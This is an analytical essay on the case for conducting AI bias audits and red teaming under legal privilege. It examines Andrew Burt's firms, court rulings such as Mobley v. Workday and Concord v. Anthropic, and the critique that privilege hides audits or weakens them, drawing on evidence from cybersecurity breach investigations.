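# Andrew Burt's case for conducting AI model audits under legal privilege

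## Burt's argument for testing AI models under legal privilege

Andrew Burt, an American lawyer, argues that companies should put lawyers in charge of testing their AI models so that attorney-client privilege under US law protects the results. A company could then look for faults in a model without creating evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

An AI audit is a structured test of an AI system against stated criteria such as bias, safety or legal compliance. The company that owns the system can run the audit itself or bring in outsiders. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, auditors had no standard method in 2021. Some examined a system's code and the data from its results, while others interviewed employees about its likely effects. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful or unlawful output in order to find its weaknesses.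 Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, trace the name to Cold War conflict simulations, from which cybersecurity teams borrowed it.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. If a rejected job applicant sues the maker of a hiring model for discrimination, the applicant's lawyers can ask for every bias test the company ran and for engineers' emails about the results, and they can question the engineers under oath.

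Attorney-client privilege ("privilege" for short) exempts lawyers and clients from disclosing confidential communications they made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover business advice. The law firm Epstein Becker Green gives the usual justification that privilege encourages clients to be frank with their lawyers. Work-product protection separately shields material prepared for litigation, most strongly where it shows a lawyer's thinking. A company can lose privilege, which lawyers call waiver, usually by disclosing the material to outsiders or relying on it in court. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so the applicant's lawyers can still ask an engineer how the model behaves, even if they never see the report.

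### Burt's firms

Burt was a policy adviser to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division and then chief legal officer at Immuta, a data governance company, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*. He recalls in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* (2026) that he and Patrick Hall founded a law firm in 2019 that took only AI work. The firm employed data scientists as well as lawyers. It was first called bnh.ai and later Luminos.Law, according to IAPP's *Andrew Burt*. ZwillGen, a technology and privacy law firm, announced in January 2025 that it had bought the firm. Andrews reported in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law* that the deal closed on 31 December 2024.

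By then Burt had a second company, Luminos.AI (also written LuminosAI), which sells software for checking AI systems against legal requirements. Burt dates its founding to 2023, while Andrews puts the spin-off in spring 2024. Burt told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that law firms cannot take outside capital, so turning the firm's in-house tools into a product required a separate business. One of Luminos.AI's first six products was a tool for managing legal privilege.

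### From the test record to the lawyer

Good testing produces a lot of written material. Eichen and colleagues, who worked with Burt at Luminos.Law when they published their article in 2024, write that a red team produces messages between testers, notes on each step, a record of attempted fixes, and a report. In ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), Burt's advice is to "Document, document, document." He explains that without a standard way of capturing results, a red team struggles to understand what it has found, and even more to explain it to the people who build the model.

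In a lawsuit, the same record can harm the company. If the maker of the hiring model never tested it for bias, an applicant who sues has to pay an expert to do the analysis. If the company did test it and the applicant obtains the report in discovery, the applicant gets the analysis for free, along with the date the company learned of the fault. What a company knew, and when, often affects whether it is liable and how much it pays. Eichen and colleagues say that opponents will look for proof that the company knew of a flaw, particularly if it cannot show that it acted on the finding. The risk is therefore modest if the company fixed the fault it found and serious if it did not.

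In Burt's argument, a company that expects its opponents to read its test reports has a reason to test less or to record little of what it finds. Either response leaves faults in place, because engineers miss them or lack the records that would help fix them. If a lawyer directs the testing in order to advise the company on its legal exposure, and privilege covers the report, the company can test thoroughly and record everything. It then finds and fixes more faults. This reasoning applies the usual justification for legal privilege to a client's software.

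Eichen and colleagues state the deterrent most clearly, writing of a "countervailing disincentive" to create documentation. Burt's statements are briefer. In his 2024 post, he says that because his firm had both lawyers and data scientists, it could do the legal analysis, write the testing plan and run the tests "under legal privilege". The abstract of his Harvard Business Review article *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (2024) lists documentation and legal privilege together as points of emphasis in coordinating a red team. In *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library* (2025), he writes that lawyers "must be at the center" of managing AI's risks, and that customers can now automate their tests "all under legal privilege". He also grants, at the start of a 2019 Harvard Business Review article, that transparency can help with fairness, discrimination and trust. Eponymous Pickle's *An AI Transparency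 Risk Paradox* (2019) reproduces that opening.

Privilege also explains how Burt can tell clients to document everything. Thorough notes make a test record dangerous in court, so it would be odd for a lawyer to recommend them without a plan to protect them.

Burt also wants the testing plan to follow from an analysis of liability, with each test tied to a "degradation objective", the term his firm, ZwillGen, uses for a harm the system might cause. The firm's unsigned *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024) gives the practical reason. A generative model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can check every weakness, so the team has to rank the harms before it starts. The guide's examples include a model that reproduces copyrighted text, one that reveals personal information, and a chatbot that gives directions to the nearest McDonald's although the company has told users that it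 cannot see where they are. The last could matter to a regulator who compares it with the company's privacy policy.

Ranking harms by liability saves testing time. It also helps the claim of privilege, which Eichen and colleagues think is strongest when a test mainly aims to check compliance with a specific law or find output that could create liability. But a ranking by legal exposure only partly matches a ranking by how badly people get hurt, so a serious harm that no statute covers may rank low. The firm's guide leaves room for such harms. Burt told IAPP that legal thresholds for bias testing are "not the ceiling, it's the floor". In a podcast interview, Red Clover Advisors' *AI Governance at Scale*, he said the point was to avoid doing bad things and hurting people, not only to avoid being sued.

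### Does fear of discovery deter audits?

Burt's argument depends on companies now holding back from testing because legal opponents might read the results. The most direct account comes from Cathy O'Neil, founder of the auditing firm ORCAA. She told The Markup in 2021 that companies' lawyers turned her down because, if she found a problem they couldn't fix, they would have "lost plausible deniability", and they did not want to be "the next cigarette company". She called this the most common reason she failed to get a job. Several auditors told The Markup that companies didn't want the scrutiny or the legal trouble it might bring, especially for products they market.

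I would be a mistake to wave this away.

O'Neil was well placed to hear why companies refused audits, and lawyers had little motive to invent such an unflattering reason. But this is one auditor's account of what other people told her, and she heard only from companies that had got as far as talking to an auditor. It includes no count of the audits that fear of discovery prevented, and no comparison between companies that could test under privilege and companies that could not.

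Her account also fits Burt's remedy less well than it first seems, because the lawyers she describes were afraid of knowing. Privilege can keep a report from a plaintiff, but the company still knows what the report found. Eichen and colleagues warn that opposing lawyers can question employees about what the tests showed, even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report. A company that suspects a fault it can't repair therefore still has much of its original reason not to look for it. Privilege should help more when the fault is fixable and the company is worried about an embarrassing document.

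Newer evidence is similar. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns companies' in-house lawyers that AI testing can become a "discovery trap". The example is *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court in California in December 2025 treated the prompts and settings one side had used in an investigation as the most protected kind of work product, because they reflected lawyers' thinking about how to question an AI system. The case shows that litigators worry about test records, but it concerned an investigation, not a company's decision about whether to audit its own product. It doesn't show that companies skip audits because of this worry, and the people who say they do mostly sell audits or legal advice.

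Burt himself often attributes missing tests to causes other than fear of lawsuits. *A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars* (Burt, 2025) describes a typical review, in which a data scientist asks a lawyer whether a model can go live. After three weeks of emails, the lawyer learns that nobody has tested the model for bias, but doesn't know which tests to recommend. Burt says the whole process usually takes three to six months, and that companies respond by either cutting the review short or letting it delay the launch.

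Burt has since offered other explanations. In *Companies Aren't Getting AI Governance Wrong. They're Building the Wrong AI Evals*, Burt (2026) blames badly designed tests. These tests ask a single AI judge one broad question, such as "Is this response biased?", and so miss serious risks while flagging trivial ones. On the Red Clover Advisors podcast, he blamed committees of junior staff who lack the authority to stop a product, and people's habit of ignoring risks until they "blow up in our faces". He expected this to change only after big failures and serious fines. The Markup gave another explanation in 2021, which was that companies had no obligation to hire an auditor.

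None of this refutes the claim about discovery, since a company can be slow, badly organised and afraid all at once. But these are competing explanations for the same missing tests, and the one about slow review weakens the case for Burt's remedy. If tests don't happen because companies are waiting for lawyers, requiring lawyers to direct the tests could make things worse. Burt's answer is to automate much of the lawyers' work, which is the business he is now in.

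The last step of the argument, from finding faults to fixing them, has the least support. Removing a deterrent to testing does not by itself give a company a reason to fix what it finds. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher who has audited facial recognition systems, told The Markup that a good audit can still lead to no accountability from the company.

### What the Luminos companies sell

Burt has a commercial interest in the argument. His law firm sold privileged testing, and his software company, LuminosAI, sells tools for asserting privilege. He is also a legal adviser to the law firm ZwillGen, which has disclosed that one of its affiliates is an investor in LuminosAI. The two businesses sell products together, and in July 2025 ZwillGen (2025) announced "automated and privileged assessments" on the LuminosAI platform. The international law firm DLA Piper also offers lawyer-led red teaming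 and published a review of it, *AI legal red teaming one year in*, in 2025. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the sellers' own reports of success should count for little.

The software deals mainly with confidentiality. In *Legal Privilege Manager*, LuminosAI tells customers to stop discussing AI risks over email or Slack and to move those discussions into a restricted system, where users agree to confidentiality terms before they write anything down. LuminosAI's *Data & Model Testing Tools* adds access logs and on-screen privilege warnings. These are sensible precautions, because a company can lose privilege by sharing information carelessly. The advertising also quotes an unnamed customer who says that being able to assert privilege let it examine its "thorniest issues with full transparency". Burt's incentive argument predicts this effect, but the quotation is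 an anonymous endorsement on a sales page.

Software can't supply the legal purpose that privilege requires. Burt writes in his Law Library announcement that lawyers "can assert legal privilege over every step in the process", but the product also screens out low-risk systems before any legal review. A company can assert privilege over anything, and a judge then decides whether the claim holds. Eichen and colleagues note that courts do not protect routine business work merely because a lawyer was involved. In *The Future of AI Governance Is Here*, Burt (2026) writes that a later product, Lighthouse, turns test results into a plain-English account of a system's potential legal risks, "formatted like a legal memo". If the privilege claim failed, that document would be far more useful to a plaintiff than a table of scores.

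LuminosAI now also markets its reports as evidence for court. In *The Luminos Platform*, the company offers a "Litigation Defense Record", described as "admissible evidence of your governance process", and a second package formatted for regulators. In *Use Cases*, another unnamed customer says that a plaintiff's lawyer demanded its AI testing documents in discovery, that Luminos had generated every report the customer needed, and that the case was dismissed at summary judgment. The company gives no case name, court or date. These claims are advertising and do not show that the reports win cases.

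The sales pitch conflicts with privilege, because a company that relies on a report in its defence gives up privilege over that report, and possibly over related material it would rather withhold. LuminosAI addresses this by letting customers switch privilege on for each test, according to its guide *AI Governance, AI Evaluations & AI Risk Management*, which it last reviewed in June 2026. In the same guide, the company promises "privilege-protected evidence", which is close to a contradiction, since a party shows evidence to the court and withholds what is privileged. A company could run some tests to disclose and others to keep privileged, an arrangement known as two-track testing, but it would have to decide which was which before it saw the results.

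By November 2026, LuminosAI's marketing had shifted further away from privilege. Its home page did not mention privilege and offered tests that business users could run without "waiting for legal review", with a report they could share with "anyone who asks whether your agent was tested". LuminosAI still advertises elsewhere that customers can reach outside counsel at ZwillGen through the platform. But a test that no lawyer ordered, and whose report is shared with anyone who asks, has almost no claim to privilege.

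## How a privileged audit is set up and what courts have protected

In their 2024 article, Eichen and colleagues also set out a procedure for privileged testing. They wrote it for red teaming, but almost every step would suit a bias test too. No court had yet ruled directly on whether privilege covers AI red teaming, so they based their best assessment on older cases about other kinds of investigation and offered "no guarantees".

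The procedure is meant to give the company, before anyone sues, good answers to two questions a judge is expected to ask: why the company ran the test and who has seen the results.

### Two tracks

Most federal courts use the primary-purpose test to decide whether privilege applies. The judge weighs the legal and business reasons for a communication, and privilege applies only if the company mainly wanted legal advice. This is awkward for AI audits because a company usually has both reasons. For example, one audit of a hiring model can help the company both pick good candidates and avoid being sued.

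Two-track testing is meant to establish in advance which work is privileged. Eichen and colleagues take the idea from litigation over a customer data breach at the retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another at the direction of outside lawyers. The court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged because Target had kept the two apart. For an AI model, the product team would test performance while another team, working for lawyers, looked for output that could break particular laws. Eichen and colleagues want different people on each track, and different vendors if the company hires outside testers.

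Two-track testing costs more, and it protects only the lawyers' track. If the product team finds the bias in its own ordinary testing, a plaintiff can demand that record. The arrangement is therefore most useful for faults that only the lawyers' team would have looked for.

The legal track starts with an outside law firm. Courts accept privilege more readily for outside counsel's communications than for those of a company's own lawyers. The clearest path is for the firm to do the testing itself. If it needs technical experts, it should hire and direct them, because courts have extended privilege to outside experts whose work a lawyer needs in order to understand technical matters and give advice. The engagement letter should say that the testers are there to help the firm advise on liability. The lawyers should also record how they relied on the findings, and the reports should link each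 result to a legal consequence.

The company then has to restrict access to the results. Eichen and colleagues would limit them to employees whose jobs involve dealing with the legal risks, track every copy, and tell recipients not to pass anything on. Those employees could include the engineers who repair the model, but Eichen and colleagues advise keeping the group as small as possible. Outside the company, the safest course is to disclose nothing, or only a general statement without findings. A company that shows a regulator a summary can lose its privilege over the full report and related documents. Courts are more likely to find such a waiver if the company disclosed the material for tactical advantage, released only the favourable part, or revealed a lot of detail.

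Privilege does not protect the underlying facts from discovery, even if the audit is kept perfectly secret. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the leading case, the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the facts they describe. Test results are harder to classify. The result of a bias test, which is a calculation on a set of data, could count either as a fact about the model or as part of the lawyer's advice. A federal court in California had to decide this question in 2026.

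### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting. It rates the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, 2026).

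In April 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to hand over its bias tests, including the data, code and results. They argued that data scientists had written the code, that regulations had determined the test settings, and that Workday's lawyers were giving business advice. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, reports their complaint that "parking an attorney on a datafile" does not make technical work privileged.

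Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday on 29 May 2026, finding that the company had shown more than "mere direction" by lawyers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had represented that its attorneys "curated the data" for the tests and that the overall purpose was legal advice, not business use. It had not submitted the data to a regulator. It also supported its claim with a detailed declaration from an in-house lawyer and had restricted the tests to people who needed them to give legal advice.

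Beeler thought *Upjohn*, which the plaintiffs relied on, was the wrong comparison because it concerned employees talking to lawyers rather than data that lawyers had selected. She preferred *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, in which a federal court in Georgia held in 2004 that a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to organise and analyse it could be privileged, because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking, but that the raw data behind a statistical analysis was not. Favro adds in *AI Governance* that Beeler accepted that the code was technical but did not think this defeated the claim, given how closely the lawyers had guided the testing.

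This reasoning supports Burt's proposal, though some versions more than others. If a lawyer picks the jobs, years and groups to compare, the test data would reveal those choices, but the lawyer makes far fewer choices when software runs the same standard bias test on every model. A company that relies on automated testing, as Burt now recommends, may have trouble showing the kind of lawyer's involvement that persuaded Beeler.

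The plaintiffs also argued waiver. Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias, and the plaintiffs said it could not advertise the tests and then withhold them. Beeler held that referring to the "mere existence" of the tests outside litigation was not enough. Houston Harbaugh stresses that Workday had not argued in the case that its tools were unbiased. Beeler also rejected the plaintiffs' two other waiver arguments, that Workday had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and that it had given an outside auditor its 2023 test data for Spotlight, another screening tool.

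It is less clear how many tools the ruling covers. Favro says the privileged tests covered Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and a third tool, Fetch. But the passage Houston Harbaugh quotes from the order mentions lawyer-directed testing only of Candidate Skills Match. Strydom describes the ruling the same way, so the narrower reading is safer.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports, which give the government a demographic breakdown of an employer's workforce, and its filings with the federal office that checks contractors' compliance with employment law. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so she found these documents relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. The plaintiffs therefore got some evidence about Workday's knowledge without seeing the tests.

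The plaintiffs did not get the applicant data held for Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. District Judge Rita Lin, who oversees the case, later asked for reconsideration of whether Workday possessed the data because it was stored on Workday's servers. In July the court found that it did not. According to Strydom, the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing. Beeler also dismissed as moot a request for applicants' names, because the plaintiffs had admitted they didn't need them.

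A privileged bias test is more useful to a company when its opponents can't easily repeat it, and the fight over customer data shows how hard the underlying facts can be to get. The plaintiffs could in principle run their own test on the raw records, but they had to ask the employers for them, and some employers told them to ask Workday. In November 2026, Workday opposed class treatment of the case partly on the ground that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age. By Workday's account, reported by Bot Mutiny, the data from discovery contained no ages. The court has not ruled on that argument and will hear the class dispute on 9 March 2027.

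On 24 June 2026, Lin upheld the privilege ruling, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. A district judge reviewing this sort of order asks whether the magistrate judge clearly got it wrong, so Lin did not have to decide the question afresh. Her approval gives the ruling some extra weight, but it is still one discovery order in one case and does not bind other courts. No one has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

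Law firms that advise employers already treat the order as a template. Houston Harbaugh calls it a "roadmap", and Maatman and colleagues tell companies that use AI in hiring to put their bias testing under lawyers' direction. One favourable order is enough to make that advice reasonable, provided the lawyers do the selecting and analysing that Beeler described.

### Where protection stopped

About eight months before the Workday ruling, OpenAI lost a privilege claim over a document much like those red teams produce. Authors and news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and it had withheld a spreadsheet of prompts and its models' outputs. OpenAI said its employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel advised them to work together on copyright compliance, and that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice.

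On 1 October 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI* held that a spreadsheet was a business document. In *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, Favro explains that the court ruled this way because the spreadsheet had no label marking it as privileged or even confidential, and no comments from in-house counsel. Two entries suggested that someone should contact the lawyers, but that was not enough to make it privileged.

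OpenAI also set up a Slack channel for legal questions at its general counsel's direction. The court reviewed the channel message by message and protected only those that asked for or gave legal advice. In other Slack messages about model safety and training, employees discussed not following legal advice, without saying what the advice was. The court found that messages like these were not privileged. It did protect passages that recorded the lawyers' advice, including advice on technical risks, so a technical subject did not rule out privilege.

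The two cases are easy to reconcile, at least on their facts. Workday could show what its lawyers had done to the data, while OpenAI could show mostly that lawyers had encouraged the work. A label would have helped OpenAI a little, and Favro recommends one, along with a sentence written at the time to explain the document's purpose. But a restricted channel or an on-screen privilege warning can't supply legal advice that nobody asked for or gave. (*United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 ruling that lawyers often cite alongside these, concerned a criminal defendant's own use of a chatbot and not an audit.)

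In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents, including material on how its AI review board worked. The insurer had used an AI tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* treats the order as a victory over corporate secrecy but does not mention privilege. The order shows that a court can make a company disclose material about its internal AI reviews, but it can't be counted as a defeat for privilege without some sign that UnitedHealth claimed it.

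*Concord v. Anthropic* concerns a different danger, which arises when a party wants to use its tests in court. The plaintiffs, music publishers who had accused Anthropic of copyright infringement, had investigators prompt its Claude models to see whether they would reproduce song lyrics. The publishers planned to have witnesses testify that they had obtained infringing lyrics even after Anthropic added safeguards, using prompts that "anyone could do", but did not want to hand over the failed attempts.

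Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled on 18 December 2025 that Anthropic needed the failures to cross-examine those witnesses. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she compared the results to a fraction. A party that puts forward the numerator (its successes) must also reveal the denominator (all its attempts). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) observes that an investigator who gets lyrics from 1% of prompts has found something quite different from one who gets them every time.

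She ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, that their investigators and client witnesses had used after the lawsuit began. This included prompts that lawyers had written and given to those witnesses. Cox notes that lawyer-drafted prompts stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them.

The waiver had limits, because how much a party must reveal depends on what it wants its tests to prove. The publishers had also tested Claude before they sued, but they meant to use those tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that the infringement was wilful. Van Keulen thought statistics would give Anthropic enough to respond to those points, so she refused to order the publishers to produce the prompts themselves. The statistics had to be fairly detailed, with separate counts of infringing outputs, disputed ones, successful safeguards and other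 harmless results.

*Concord* mainly concerned work-product protection. A company that tests a model before launch, when it does not expect a lawsuit, may lack that protection and would then have to rely on attorney-client privilege. But the fairness argument is similar for both. Eichen and colleagues had already warned that courts do not let companies use privilege "as both a sword and a shield".

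### A hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.70

Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applicants. Its outside lawyers choose a set of past applications, with 1,000 people from each of two groups, and hire a data scientist to run the applications through the model. The model selects 300 people (30%) from the first group and 210 (21%) from the second, so the impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. To reach the customary threshold of 0.80, the model would have needed to select 240 people from the second group. The lawyers write a memo on what the gap could mean under discrimination law.

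Now a rejected applicant sues. The memo is probably privileged, as are the lawyers' messages with the data scientist about what to test. If the court follows *Mobley*, the selected data set, the test code and the table showing 0.70 are probably privileged too. The company would have to prove that the privilege applies, with evidence like Workday's declaration and an engagement letter that states the legal purpose. If a product manager had ordered the same test to decide whether the model was ready to sell, the company would probably have to give the plaintiff the table, even if the manager had copied in a lawyer.

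The original application records and the model's decisions about real applicants are not privileged. A plaintiff who obtains them can calculate an impact ratio independently. The plaintiff's lawyers can also question engineers about how the model works and which groups it tends to reject. An earlier test by the product team stays open to discovery, even if the company's lawyers later received a copy.

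The 0.70 figure is the hardest item to classify as protected or unprotected. Opposing lawyers can question employees about facts they learned from a privileged report, so an engineer who has read the memo might have to say that the model selects the second group less often. It is uncertain whether she would also have to give the figure. It would reveal some of the lawyers' thinking if they had chosen particular jobs and years because those looked legally risky, but it would look much more like a plain fact about the model if they had counted every applicant. Favro warns that a court may treat the data as underlying facts if the company fails to show how it reflects its lawyers' thinking.

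Suppose the company then retrains the model, a second privileged test gives a ratio of 0.85, and the company wants to tell the jury. If an executive testifies that testing found no serious bias, the plaintiff will ask for the first test and any others the company ran, and *Concord* suggests that a judge would order the company to produce at least some of them. The lawyers' memo might stay protected, since the judge should order disclosure only of what fairness requires, but the jury would still hear about the first test's ratio of 0.70. That might not be disastrous if the company fixed the fault promptly, but it would be much worse if the company had sold the model for another year first.

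Advertising carries the same risk to a lesser degree. After *Mobley*, the company has some support for stating publicly that it tests its model for bias. Publishing the 0.85 result would be riskier, because the company would be disclosing a favourable result while withholding an unfavourable one.

The employers who bought the model may also be sued over the same rejections, and Strydom points out that they can't count on a vendor's privileged tests to defend their own decisions. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to consider negotiating for access to a vendor's bias-test results before they sign a contract. A vendor that agreed could lose its privilege over the results by sharing them, unless it and the employer had a common legal interest.

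## The objection that privilege hides and weakens audits

One objection to privileged audits is that they reduce accountability, because people outside the company never learn what the tests found. Another is about quality, because the company itself may also learn less if lawyers run the testing to keep it confidential.

Few critics have written specifically about privileged AI audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, because its survey of who audits AI covers Burt's former firm, Luminos.Law. Most other critics write about audits that companies control or keep secret, whether or not lawyers are involved. The best evidence on privilege itself comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers have directed investigations for years.

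### What outsiders can't see

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu use "audit-washing" to describe a company taking credit for an audit that was too weak to show whether the system is lawful or safe. The term is modeled on "greenwashing". Their examples are mostly weak or self-run audits. In one, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against its services.

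Privilege makes it easier for a company to announce that it tests for bias while withholding every result, as Workday did with its "AI Fact Sheet". A job applicant who reads the fact sheet can't tell how thorough the audit was or whether it found bias.

The dispute over the hiring-software company HireVue shows that outsiders can challenge a company's account of an audit when they have more information about it. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release about an audit by ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, quoting its finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. But ORCAA had looked at only one test for early-career candidates. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the auditors read that test's documentation and interviewed people, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models. Brookings says that HireVue misrepresented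 the audit and restricted access to it with a nondisclosure agreement.

HireVue disagreed, telling The Markup that it had made the report publicly available and that the press release had specified the narrow scenario. It also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. Both accounts of the report's availability could be true if anyone could get it but had to accept the agreement first. O'Neil declined to comment.

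The HireVue dispute is relevant because critics could compare the company's press release with the audit report. If HireVue had kept the report privileged and advertised only that it tests for bias, critics would have had no report to check the claim against. The dispute isn't evidence that privilege causes exaggeration, since nobody has suggested that privilege covered this audit.

Birhane and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to assess what different kinds of auditors achieve. They could trace changes in company practice, and even government action, to audits by journalists. They could say very little about what Luminos.Law had achieved, because the firm marketed much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Its public work included some guidance on standards, a bias calculator for New York City's hiring law and an audit of RoBERTa, an open-source language model. The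 lack of public evidence doesn't show that the firm's private audits failed, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a client that quietly repaired its model from one that did nothing.

The best reply is that without privilege companies wouldn't run many of these tests, as O'Neil's account of frightened company lawyers suggests. A secret test that leads to a repair is better for applicants than no test. Brookings gives the example of Amazon, which found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. Future applicants still benefited, but the women the tool had already assessed couldn't have known about the bias until Reuters reported it a few years later.

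Publishing an audit doesn't guarantee that the company will fix the problems it finds, either. Goodman and Tréhu describe the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned, which ended in 2020 with a harsh 89-page public report. The company's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all. The AI Now Institute, which researches the tech industry's power, is sceptical of audits in general. It argues that they can turn into a "checkbox" exercise and distract from firm limits on what companies may do. Abolishing privilege would not satisfy that objection, which applies in much the same way to published audits.

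Still, the reply assumes that companies must choose between a secret test and no test, and some have found an alternative. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, let researchers from Northeastern University examine seven of its models, along with data and source code. The code and data stayed confidential, but the researchers kept the right to report publicly on the audit. They didn't publish bias figures for the finished models, so the audit was only partly open. Pymetrics also volunteered for it, which a company that expected a bad result probably wouldn't do.

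### Can plaintiffs run their own tests?

Defenders of privilege can also point out that a plaintiff who can't get the company's bias test can still get the records and hire an expert to run another.

This works reasonably well when a large employer builds a model and uses it on its own applicants, because one defendant holds both the model and the records. It works much less well when a vendor sells the model to hundreds of employers. Brookings notes that proving algorithmic discrimination often requires hiring data on many candidates, which plaintiffs may have to seek from one employer at a time, as in the Workday case.

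Small samples then become a problem. The hiring model in the earlier example selected 30% of one group and 21% of the other. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the model treated the groups alike. If the plaintiff instead gets records from one employer, with 100 applicants in each group, the same gap would arise by chance about one time in seven, and no court would find the gap persuasive by itself. The plaintiff could combine records from several employers, but the vendor's lawyers would object that the employers may have used different settings for different jobs.

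A plaintiff could also run invented applicants through the model. Pymetrics's auditors used artificial data to stress-test its code, but they had the company's cooperation. A plaintiff would need a court order for access to the model and enough money to pay experts.

Even where the reply works, it helps only people who sue. Journalists and academic researchers have no right to discovery, and most rejected applicants never find out they have a reason to sue. So the accountability objection is strong against vendors of widely used models, but weaker against a company that tests a system it uses on its own applicants.

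### The missing breach reports

The complaint about quality has better evidence, although that evidence concerns cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others to learn how the pursuit of confidentiality affects how companies respond to these attacks. Lawyers now often direct the response, partly because their involvement may keep the findings out of a later lawsuit.

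None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up.

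Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings, especially one from 2020 about the bank Capital One. After hackers stole data on 100 million customers, the bank's outside law firm directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report anyway, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been much different if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. The court also noted that the report had gone to technical and management staff, and that Mandiant had already been working for the bank. One lawyer told the researchers that he used to get written reports about 75% of the time and now went without them at least that often.

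The lawyers also restricted who could hear the findings. Most kept strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and the staff who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had supplied what the lawyers needed. Some lawyers didn't want written recommendations. One feared that a client would follow three of nine recommendations and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have prevented.

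Investigators thought that the lack of a report hurt companies later. Nobody could check a year later whether the company had fixed the weaknesses, and IT departments had less to show managers when asking for money. Lawyers also garbled technical advice when passing it along. The lawyers were less worried, and many thought spoken briefings were enough, though several disagreed.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. But the lawyers were describing their own habits, and they had no obvious reason to make themselves look bad.

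### Would stronger privilege help?

A good reply on Burt's side is that the lawyers stopped asking for reports because they no longer trusted privilege to protect them, so the remedy would be privilege that companies can rely on. Burt tells clients to document everything, which is the opposite of what many breach lawyers do. If courts follow the Workday ruling, companies will have less reason to avoid writing down their test results. If courts instead treat AI audits the way the Virginia court treated Mandiant's report, the breach lawyers' habits will probably spread.

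Proposals for a more reliable privilege already exist in cybersecurity. The *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), by a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, found no settled law on when security documents are privileged. It recommended a separate, qualified cybersecurity privilege that would apply whether or not a lawyer took part. An opponent could still get material by showing a substantial need for it and no other way to obtain it. Companies could also share information with law enforcement without waiving the privilege.

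Schwarcz and colleagues think this plan protects too much because it would cover routine security testing before any attack, which could deprive plaintiffs and regulators of evidence that a company had been careless. They also think it protects too little to be much help to companies that want to share findings with insurers, auditors or business partners.

They propose a privilege that begins with the attack and covers the company's response to it, including messages among its technical staff. The company could share the material with outsiders without waiving the privilege. They also suggest limiting the use of a company's later repairs as evidence that its earlier security was bad, as US courts already do with repairs after physical accidents. In exchange, companies would have to disclose more about serious attacks. One version would extend existing federal reporting duties to more companies.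 A more ambitious version would require automatic collection of server logs and other evidence, which plaintiffs could obtain.

An equivalent for AI might protect a company's analysis of a fault while requiring it to keep and disclose the model's decisions and the data needed to test them. That would also address much of the accountability objection and remove the main reason for having lawyers direct the tests.

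### What carries over to AI testing

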